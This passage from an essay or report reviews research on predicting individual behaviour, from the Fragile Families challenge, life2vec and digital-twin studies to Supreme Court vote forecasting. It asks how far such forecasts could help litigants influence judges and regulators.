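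Regulators can use such devices. If an agency picks 100 of 1,000 firms for inspection by lottery, each firm faces a 10% chance, and no firm can use a model to learn that it is safe to break the rules this year. Judges can't decide cases at random, because the law requires them to give reasons and treat like cases alike. Courts can instead assign judges at random, which protects them against forum selection but doesn't stop a litigant from tailoring a brief once the judge is known.

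Patterns may also disappear when people exploit them. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy can break down under another, because people change their expectations and behaviour when the policy changes. For example, a government that finds lower unemployment in years of higher inflation can't rely on raising inflation to create jobs, since workers and firms will come to expect the higher prices and adjust. Perdomo describes this argument, known as the Lucas critique, as a turning point in macroeconomics.

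The same could happen to a company that studies a regulator. Suppose a commission approves 80% of applications that come with letters of support from local mayors and 50% of those without. The company starts collecting letters for every project, sound or not. If the commissioners had treated the letters as a sign of quality, they will give them less weight once they notice that unsound projects have them too. A company with one application may benefit before anyone notices, but a company with hundreds gives the commissioners many more chances to notice.

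The prosecutor's method in *Bayesian Persuasion* doesn't lose its effect in this way, because it exploits the judge's standard of proof rather than a habit the judge has failed to notice. The judge knows the design from the start and still convicts.

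## Prediction tests on records of people's lives and purchases

The prosecutors and litigants in the examples above used hypothetical models that were right 75% or 80% of the time. Researchers have tested real models by training them on records of people's pasts and comparing the forecasts with what those people did next. These models forecast a teenager's grades or a family's eviction poorly, births within three years moderately well, and a person's whereabouts in the next hour much better.

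### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study (renamed Future of Families in 2023) has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 contest based on the study's data. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, drawn from interviews, home visits and psychological tests between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, whether it had faced material hardship, whether a parent had been laid off, and whether a parent had taken part in job training. The teams could train their models on the outcomes of half the families, and the organisers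 scored the forecasts on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

The best R² was about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, not far above the 0 that comes from predicting the average. A simple regression did nearly as well as the winners and better than many entries. It used only four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or of something closely related, from when the child was nine.

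The teams used very different methods, yet their forecasts were closer to one another than the best forecast was to the actual outcomes. Errors depended mostly on which family was being predicted and hardly at all on the method. For eviction, layoff and job training, the large errors were for the families that experienced the event, the ones a landlord or a charity would most want to identify.

Because the six outcomes could have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast on school days. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, and most outcomes were still hard to predict. Even for the much easier ones, the elaborate procedure typically predicted little better than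 a very simple one. They used standard machine-learning methods, so a newer kind of model might do better. But where a simple rule does nearly as well as the best model, anyone who knows a few facts about a person can make the forecast, and AI gives the forecaster little extra power.

### Why life outcomes resist prediction

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades had turned out far above or far below the forecast of the best model. Their explanation divides a model's average squared error into two parts:

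prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. Suppose 100 children have the same record and their grades average 3.0 on a four-point scale. A model with the correct average would predict 3.0 for all of them and still be wrong about most. Learning error arises when the model gets the average wrong. If it predicts 2.8 because its training data included too few children like these, this adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the average squared error.

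Some of the irreducible error found in the interviews came from events after the record ended. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy, stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella's grades fell, and she later dropped out of school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy called Charles, who got 1.75. During the term being measured, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then ordered him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

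Other causes existed at the time but were missing from the data. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 for Lola, and she got 3.75. The survey did ask Hennessey how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". That put her in the same category as children whose mothers were merely distant, although Hennessey's mother fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out. The model predicted 2.71 for Hennessey, and she got 1.25.

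Learning error is large because lives have many causes and surveys cover few people. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 families. Recruiting more families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Asking more questions can reduce irreducible error but makes learning harder.

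*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that error is irreducible only for a particular set of data, and that other data might reduce it. Technology companies hold records that no survey collects, such as a phone's location history, which might have revealed Lola's neighbour. It is harder to think of a record made when Bella was nine that would have pointed to her father's later death.

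### Danish lives as sentences

Denmark's government registers hold administrative records on every resident. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argued that data this detailed make accurate predictions about individuals possible. They turned each person's jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses from 2008 to 2015 into a dated sequence of events, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on millions of these sequences. They used the resulting model, life2vec, to predict who would die in the four years from January 2016.

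News reports widely repeated the model's 78.8% accuracy. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), the team's research group, explained the figure in a published set of answers. More than 95% of people in the age group studied, 35 to 65, survived the four years, so a rule that always guessed "survive" would be over 95% accurate. The team therefore weighted the test as if it contained 50,000 people who died and 50,000 who survived, which means guessing would score 50%.

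The same model's results look quite different in the population. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 people die, which is about the most that the lab's description allows, and that the model recognises deaths and survivals equally well, at 78.8% each. It would flag 39 of the 50 who die, but also 201 of the 950 who survive. Only 16% of the people it flags would die, and its overall accuracy of 78.8% would be well below the 95% from predicting that everybody lives. The forecast would still be informative, because the death rate among the people it does not flag would be 1.4%. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who works on insurance risk, says that this is why actuaries assign risk scores instead of sorting people into dead and not dead.

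On the balanced measure, a formula using only age and sex scored 55.5%, and an older type of neural network given the same sequences scored 77.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the records and the use of neural networks to read them, and only one percentage point from the new design. (The gap was wider on the measure that Savcisens and colleagues prefer, a correlation between forecasts and outcomes, at 0.41 against 0.37.)

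Death is seldom a choice, so the team's test on emigration says more about behaviour. Its balanced accuracy was 73%. But its F1 score, a measure that is high only when a model finds most of the people concerned and raises few false alarms, was 0.13 out of 1. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of emigrants the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who emigrate. If life2vec flagged 73% of the emigrants, an F1 of 0.13 means that about 93% of the people it flagged stayed in Denmark.

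### A contest to predict births

PreFer, a 2024 Dutch contest, combined the format of Fragile Families with records on the scale of life2vec's. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of 1,382 people that covered values, relationships and plans as well as circumstances. A smaller group also had government registers, with about four million people in the training data.

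| Data | Forecast | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Regression on age, family and education | 0.19 |
| Registers | Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 |
| Registers | Transformer of the life2vec type | 0.57 |
| Registers | Best model (decision trees) | 0.59 |
| Survey | Regression on age, family and education | 0.25 |
| Survey | Regression on stated plans to have children | 0.64 |
| Survey | Best model (decision trees) | 0.76 |

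These models beat a basic demographic formula by far more than the Fragile Families winners beat theirs. The best register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged did have one. Since 15% of the register population had a child, those figures work out to an accuracy of about 87%, compared with 85% for always guessing "no". The best survey model was about 91% accurate, compared with 78% for always guessing "no".

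The language model did slightly worse than decision trees, a much older technique, even though its developers had converted the registers into ordinary prose and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on those life stories. According to the organisers, Sivak and Stulp, the team included Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about predictive AI, and won a prize for the most innovative approach. Training on more people's records would not have helped much, since the best register model gained little after the first 100,000 people.

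Asking people about their plans did improve predictions. A formula with that one piece of information outperformed every model trained on the government registers, which covered millions of people and went back to 1995, and 62% of the models trained on the survey failed to beat it. Part of the gap between the survey and register results arose because births were more common in the survey sample, and F1 rises when the event is common. After Sivak and colleagues made births equally common in both, the best survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, which was still no worse than the register model's.

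Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance, with chance deciding how quickly couples conceived, whether pregnancies lasted and whether contraception failed. A model that knew everything except the chance events scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey version of the task, depending on the assumptions. Chance therefore prevents perfect forecasts, but it explains well under half of the best survey model's error if the limit is 0.94, and a little over half if it is 0.86.

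Researchers are still trying to improve predictions with language models. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on life histories from long-running surveys. They hoped that what the model had already learned from text about how lives unfold would make up for the small number of people in the surveys. This is a sensible way to reduce learning error, but it helps less with events that happened after the record ended, such as the death of Bella's father.

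### Movement, Likes and clicks

Lundberg and colleagues, though generally pessimistic, suggest that a forecast may be accurate if it covers only the next day or so, or if a person's past behaviour is a good guide to the same behaviour in future. Everyday movement meets both conditions.

In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Song, Qu and colleagues studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people, which showed the nearest mast whenever they used their phones. They did not build a forecasting model. They measured how irregular each person's sequence of locations was, in bits of entropy, and calculated how often the best possible algorithm could name the next location. The two quantities are linked by

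S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

S is the entropy, N is the number of places the person visits, Π is the highest possible accuracy, and H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a given forecast will be right. A typical person had an entropy of about 0.8 bits. For somebody with that entropy who visits 75 places, at most about 93% of forecasts can be right. The average limit was also 93%, and it varied little between people who stayed near home and people who travelled widely.

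The 93% is an upper limit on accuracy, and no model in the study had to reach it. Simply guessing the person's usual location for that hour was right about 70% of the time. Much of this success comes from people being at home asleep or at work, and the forecast is least reliable when they go somewhere new.

For *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (2013), Krumme, Llorente and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of card transactions. Over long periods, people divided their visits among shops in very regular ways, but the order of those visits was much more random. A bank can therefore predict that a customer will go to the same supermarket about six times next month without knowing whether the customer will go there next.

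Language models have also had difficulty predicting a person's next action. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, cite Lu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that training on observed behaviour improves forecasts of later actions. Lu and colleagues took 31,865 real online shopping sessions and had language models predict the shopper's next action, such as a search or a click on a particular product. Models given only instructions matched the real action about 12% of the time. A small model fine-tuned on real sessions reached 17%, and its F1 score for predicting whether the session would end in a purchase was 0.34. A shopping page offers dozens of things to click, so 17% is far better than picking at random, and current models may well improve on it. Even so, the models could not reliably predict what a shopper would do next from a detailed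 record of clicks.

Records of small acts can also reveal lasting traits. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time, and it did so 88% of the time for a gay man and a straight man. Like life2vec's 78.8%, these scores come from a balanced comparison, and a model would make many more false identifications when searching a whole population for a small group. The scores also don't show that the model can predict what people will do, or that knowing their traits helps anyone influence them. This kind of inference may add little to what is known about officials, since anyone can already look up which president appointed an American federal judge.

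### What kind of act a contested ruling is

A judge who sets bail makes hundreds of similar decisions a year, usually choosing among a few options, and the court records each one. In these respects, bail decisions seem more like commutes than births. They also need to be forecast only weeks or months ahead, and the judge's earlier rulings are the kind of past behaviour that Lundberg and colleagues expect to be useful.

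Contested rulings are a biased sample of the work of regulators and courts, because both sides have good reason to settle when they can see how a case will end. An unusual number of the cases that reach a decision therefore have evidence that could support either outcome. Suppose a commission has granted 70% of licences, and a company applies to run a type of plant that nobody has built before. The commission's past decisions support a forecast of 70%, but they contain little information about what makes this application different. The outcome may also depend on something that happens after the forecast, such as a witness losing credibility under cross-examination or one commissioner's draft persuading another.

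The best single clue in PreFer was people's survey answers about their own plans, and judges don't give such answers about pending cases. Their questions at hearings and their past opinions replace some of that information. But even a reliable statement of intent would be of limited use for steering someone. If a couple say they want a child within two years, their behaviour becomes easier to forecast, but their answer doesn't show how to change their minds.

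Long records are best for identifying a decision-maker's general tendencies. That is enough to help a litigant choose between two courthouses, since any forecast better than chance is useful. A company trying to influence one close decision needs to know what would sway the decision-maker, and the tests on life records give little reason to think that records of past behaviour would show this.

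## Prediction tests on choices in experiments and answers to surveys

Psychology experiments record both the options people had and the choices they made, whereas records of people's lives seldom show the options they didn't take. Researchers can repeat surveys to measure how consistently people answer the same questions, which limits how accurate predictions can be (the test-retest ceiling). Language models do well on some of these tests, mostly when they have data on a person's similar choices or answers. They are much worse at predicting how people's answers to unfamiliar questions will differ, and long interviews did not help them predict what people do with real money.

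### Centaur, a model trained on 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build a single model that predicts human choices in any experiment a researcher can describe in words. They gathered 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. In many of these experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines whose pay-outs they had to discover. The researchers turned each person's session into a plain-English transcript of the instructions, the options and what the person chose, and named the collection Psych-101.

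The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices in these transcripts, and called the result Centaur. They kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained only new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. Training counted only errors on the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict those rather than the wording of the instructions.

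Binz and colleagues kept data from 10% of the participants for testing. For each choice, they gave Centaur the transcript up to that point, including all the person's earlier choices, and it assigned a probability to each option. They compared its predictions with those of the original Llama and of specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for choices between gambles.

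| Model | Average log-likelihood | Typical probability for the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | −0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' specialised models | −0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | −0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adjust to each person's earlier choices.

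Centaur also predicted choices better than its rivals when magic carpets replaced spaceships in a familiar game, and when a slot-machine game had three machines, a number absent from its training data. Answers to logic questions based on the American law school admission test were harder to predict. Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training. Centaur typically assigned a probability of only 19% to a person's actual answer, compared with 15% for Llama.

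Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist outside the project, called Centaur "pretty impressive" in The New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. The tests cover short tasks played for points or small sums, and none involves a decision that the person would have to defend in public. They therefore don't support Binz's broader claim, in the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us*, that the tool could "predict human behavior in any situation described in natural language".

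### What the 64% measures

The 64% accuracy that news reports have attributed to Centaur comes from a single test in the original paper, based on a study in which participants guessed how another player would act in four economic games. Centaur took the participant's place and guessed correctly 64% of the time when the other player was human, and 35% of the time when it was an artificial agent with matched statistics. People had shown the same pattern, and Binz and colleagues wanted to check that Centaur shared this weakness. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* applied the 64% figure to "a series of psychological experiments".

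The typical probability in the table above also happens to be 64%, but it isn't an accuracy either. In a task with two options, a model that always gave 64% to the option the person then chose would have an accuracy of 100%.

### Shortcuts and implausible behaviour

Much of the criticism concerns Centaur's use of people's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the same key five times in a row may well press it again, and a model can use this pattern without information about what the key does. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but did poorly on other tasks once they removed the earlier choices. The original paper contains a similar result. When Binz and colleagues made Centaur predict each choice separately in two experiments, it only matched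 the specialised models.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to choose J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the key presses, Centaur still predicted better than those models on two tasks.

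They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. But it predicted better with the full transcripts, so it uses some of the information in them. The participants had never seen the instruction to choose J, so a model that obeyed it would have predicted their choices badly. The result therefore weakens the case for Centaur as a model of the mind more than as a forecasting tool.

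Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. In one of their tests of short-term memory, Centaur could perfectly repeat lists of up to 64 digits, according to University of Edinburgh lecture slides on the dispute, whereas most people manage about seven. Bowers and colleagues also argue that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar doubts about inferring that a model shares people's mental processes because it matches their behaviour. Musslick (2025) replies in effect that a simulator doesn't have to explain anything to be useful. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

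Someone who only wants a forecast can agree with Musslick. Steering behaviour is harder, because whoever does it changes the situation and needs to know how the target will respond. Centaur performed well with a third slot machine but badly with a longer list of digits, and its scores on ordinary tasks did not predict this difference.

The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that a test on four tasks did not refute the broader programme but had shifted the burden of proof. A later study by Zhu and many of the Centaur team answers part of the criticism.

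### Psych-201 and the effect of turning models into assistants

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) expands the dataset to 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. It uses this new version, Psych-201, to compare models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families before and after post-training. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons step by step or interprets images.

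Base models improved from one generation to the next, but post-training made almost every model worse at predicting people. The study measures the loss with Cohen's d:

d = (difference between two average scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores)

The average loss was 0.11 for training in following instructions, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images. These are all below 0.2, the d that researchers usually call small, but the losses are growing. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The loss was largest on language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards correct answers, while people rely on rules of thumb and make mistakes. If so, tests on public chatbots understate what their developers could achieve, because developers also have the base model.

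The researchers then told the models about each participant, including age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores. This made almost no difference, with effects ranging from a d of −0.02 (slightly worse) to 0.02 (slightly better). The effect was negligible even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that the transcripts already contained each person's earlier choices, which may be more informative than a description of the person. If so, a judge's past rulings would be more useful than a biography for predicting the judge's decisions.

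Centaur predicted people better than its base model on tasks that were new to it (average d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). This is evidence that it hadn't merely memorised patterns from its training tasks, and it shows that the right kind of post-training can help. The result doesn't settle Xie and Zhu's objection, because the transcripts of the new tasks also included people's earlier choices.

### Digital twins built from interviews

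Digital twins draw on far more information than the short descriptions in Psych-201. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test, games and experiments. A language model read each person's interview and answered as that person.

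The first version of the study became known for its finding that the twins reached 85% of the test-retest ceiling on the General Social Survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) called this encouraging in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, but they could not tell how much of the survey the interviews had already covered. In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, after removing questions that overlapped with the interviews.

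| Forecast of each person's answers | Correct | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that ignores the individual already reaches 75% of the ceiling, so 85% was less impressive than it sounded. Giving a twin the interview closes half of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling, and giving it both the interview and the survey closes two-thirds. Both are still large improvements on demographic facts, which add about one percentage point.

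Park and colleagues estimate that interviewees stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since the twins still got 67.1% of the answers right after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

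### Twins of the same people on new questions

Another group, Toubia and colleagues, created a public dataset called Twin-2K-500 from the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. Twins built from those answers were 72% accurate on questions that the researchers had held back, or 88% of the ceiling. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes that ranged from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. For each outcome they calculated

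accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin's and person's answers) ÷ (range of the scale)

They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
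|---|---|---|
| None, with answers drawn at random | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made the twins only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person, and any gain over using demographic facts instead was within the margin of error. The answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and one built on Centaur, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

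The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the model gave without personal information than to those of the person it was supposed to imitate. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially respectable than the others. Both features are common in questions about public decisions. But twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which most judges and commissioners have.

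### How a twin can have high accuracy and low correlation

Suppose ten people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers average 4. When they answer again two weeks later, their answers change by an average of 0.4 points. The range of the scale is 6, so the test-retest ceiling is 1 − 0.4/6, or 93.3%. The table compares two sets of twins.

| | Answers for the ten people | Accuracy | Share of the ceiling | Correlation |
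|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | | | |
| Twins near the average | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 86.7% | 93% | 0.23 |
| Twins one point too high | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 83.3% | 89% | 1.00 |

The predictions in the first set are off by 0.8 points on average and reach 93% of the ceiling, but they show almost nothing about how people differ. Predicting 4 for everyone would be equally accurate. The predictions in the second set are all wrong but rank the ten people correctly.

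Which score matters depends on how the forecast will be used. A litigant choosing between judges needs to know which one is more sympathetic, so twins whose predictions were always one point too high would be good enough. The prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* needs to know how much proof a particular judge requires, and an error in that level could lose every case.

If answers follow a bell curve, a litigant using twins with a correlation of 0.20 could correctly pick which of two randomly chosen people has the higher answer roughly 56% of the time. That is a small advantage if the litigant is free to choose.

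### Twins built from existing records and posts

Officials are unlikely to answer 500 questions for a company that wants to influence them, so twins built from material that already exists are more relevant. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households for decades, and tested them on 183 questions that the models had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. By the same bell-curve calculation, twins with that correlation would put two random people in the right order about 70% of the time.

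A likely reason for the difference is that the hidden questions in the German test came from the same panel as the questions used to build the twins, and covered similar parts of life, such as work, family and household. In the American test, Peng and colleagues used new studies, many on subjects that the original questions barely touched. Predicting how a judge will rule on the next routine motion resembles the German test, while predicting the ruling in the first case under a new statute is closer to the American one.

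Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that twins were more accurate when the model was given the actual questions and a person's answers than when it was given a written profile summarising them. More information improved accuracy, but the gains shrank as more was added.

Posts and other ordinary writing seem to be less informative. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, measured from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. This improvement doesn't show that GPT-4 learned anything from the posts, because two smaller models had an error of only 0.47 without reading any.

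GPT-4's error also varied widely between people. It was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The models generally gave answers near the population average and did worst on unusual people, and longer samples of writing did not reliably help. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Judicial opinions also differ from Facebook posts as evidence, because they record the kind of decision a forecaster wants to predict.

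### Groups are easier to predict than individuals

Suppose 60% of 1,000 people support a proposal. A forecast of 60% is exactly right for the group, but a forecaster who knows only that figure and guesses that everyone supports the proposal will be wrong about 400 people. Individual errors can also cancel out in the group average, when one digital twin overstates a person's support and another understates it.

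Models predict groups fairly well even without data on individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that forecasts how different groups of Europeans answer opinion surveys, without interviews or individual training records. It scored 84.3% on predicting the direction of differences between groups, with half credit for predicting no difference, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On held-out questions from familiar kinds of survey, about 4.5% of a group's respondents would have had to change their answers to match the forecast, compared with 5.6% if the national result had been used as the forecast for every group.

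Errors don't cancel out when all the twins err in the same direction. Peng and colleagues found that their twins trusted other people more than the real participants did, and objected less to online targeting. Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes it about as accurate as a survey of eight to ten real people.

Twins have a similar strength and weakness in forecasting the results of experiments. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, the twins' predictions of which treatments had larger effects correlated at 0.92 with the real results, but the twins typically exaggerated the effects fivefold. Five experiments are too few to rely on, but they suggest that someone choosing between campaign messages could use such twins to pick the better one, though not to estimate how large its effect would be.

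This ability matters most for influencing courts and regulators through the public, for example in places where voters elect judges. It is much less useful against the officials themselves. A trial judge decides alone and a commission may have five members, so there are too few people for errors in predicting each person to average out.

### Whether survey answers stand in for acts

Most twin studies test what people say, but the economic games in the study by Park and colleagues come closer to testing behaviour, because participants kept or gave away real money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for twins given demographic facts and 0.29 for twins given both the interview and the survey answers.

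The interviews and surveys that predicted attitudes so well therefore did not help predict how people would treat money. People's own choices were fairly consistent, differing by only 0.21 two weeks later, but the twins acted too much like players trying to maximise their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

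Survey answers can predict behaviour well when the question is about that behaviour. In the Dutch birth contest, people's stated plans to have children were more useful for predicting births than decades of government records. The respondents had already thought about the decision, had no reason to hide their plans and were largely free to carry them out.

Judges and commissioners differ on all three counts, because the evidence may not be available yet, officials do not announce their views on pending cases, and the law, colleagues and appeal courts constrain their decisions. A twin could match a judge's answers to an attitude survey exactly and still get the judge's next ruling wrong.

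## Prediction tests on judges, regulators and legislators

Judges leave long public records of similar decisions, the kind of data that helped most in the tests on ordinary people. Even with these records, predictions of US Supreme Court decisions have been only modestly accurate. A 2026 model correctly predicted the winner in 82% of one year's cases, but always guessing that the court would overturn the lower court was right in 73%. Giving language models information about a justice's legal views improved their accuracy by about 12 percentage points in cases that divided the court.

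### Two centuries of Supreme Court rulings

The Supreme Court mostly reviews cases that a lower court has already decided, and each of its nine justices votes to affirm or reverse that decision. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes an early contest in which a simple statistical model and 83 law professors and appellate lawyers predicted decisions from the 2002 term. The model, built by Ruger and colleagues, used only six facts about each case, such as which court it came from. It predicted the winner correctly in 75% of cases, compared with 59% for the experts. But the model and the experts were about equally accurate on individual justices' votes, at 67% and 68%.

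The gap arose because some votes matter more than others, a distinction the newsletter Legalytics calls central. If the court reverses by five votes to four and a forecaster misjudges one of the five, the forecast is right about eight of the nine votes but names the wrong winner.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, tested one method on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. Their model averaged the forecasts of many decision trees and learned only from earlier terms. It was right about 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of votes. A baseline that predicted the commonest result of the previous ten terms scored 67.5% and 66.2%, so the model's gain was under 3 points on outcomes and under 6 on votes. (Katz and colleagues had picked ten terms with hindsight, which made the baseline harder to beat.)

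The model did worse relative to the baselines after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. When Stiglitz applied the same method to the term that began in October 2024, it predicted 68% of votes correctly, compared with 65% for always guessing "reverse". It predicted 75% of outcomes, but part of that accuracy came from data on how long the court had taken to decide, and quick decisions are usually unanimous. With only the facts available at oral argument, when lawyers answer the justices' questions, it predicted 73% of outcomes, the same as always guessing "reverse".

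### Why errors come in groups

Suppose a model is right about each vote 72% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all nine votes right is

0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05

or about one case in twenty. Real models get all nine right more often than that, and all nine wrong more often too, because the justices are deciding the same case. If a model expects a fight over a political question and the court unanimously disposes of the case on a technicality, the model can misjudge most of the votes at once. Justices with similar views also tend to move together, and Stiglitz notes that a justice may switch sides to stay with allies.

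Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, predicted a justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the court's earlier voting record, without considering what the case was about. Their method was right 83% of the time for courts between 1953 and 2004. Guessing that the justice sided with the majority of the other eight was right 71% of the time. When they shuffled the votes within each case, which removed any lasting alliances from the data, their method's accuracy also fell to 71%.

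The difference was largest in cases decided by five votes to four, where Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's method predicted 77% of votes correctly and the majority rule 28%. The rule is always wrong about the four dissenters, because the other eight votes split five to three against each of them. For each of the five in the majority, the other votes split four to four, so the rule guesses at random. On average, it therefore gets 2.5 of the nine votes right.

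The method that scored 83% predicts one vote from the other eight, but the court announces all nine together, so outsiders never have the eight votes in time to forecast the ninth. The 83% is therefore not a better forecast than the 72% of Katz and colleagues, though it is sometimes presented as one. The method would be more useful against a commission whose members declare their positions one at a time.

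### Forecasts by language models

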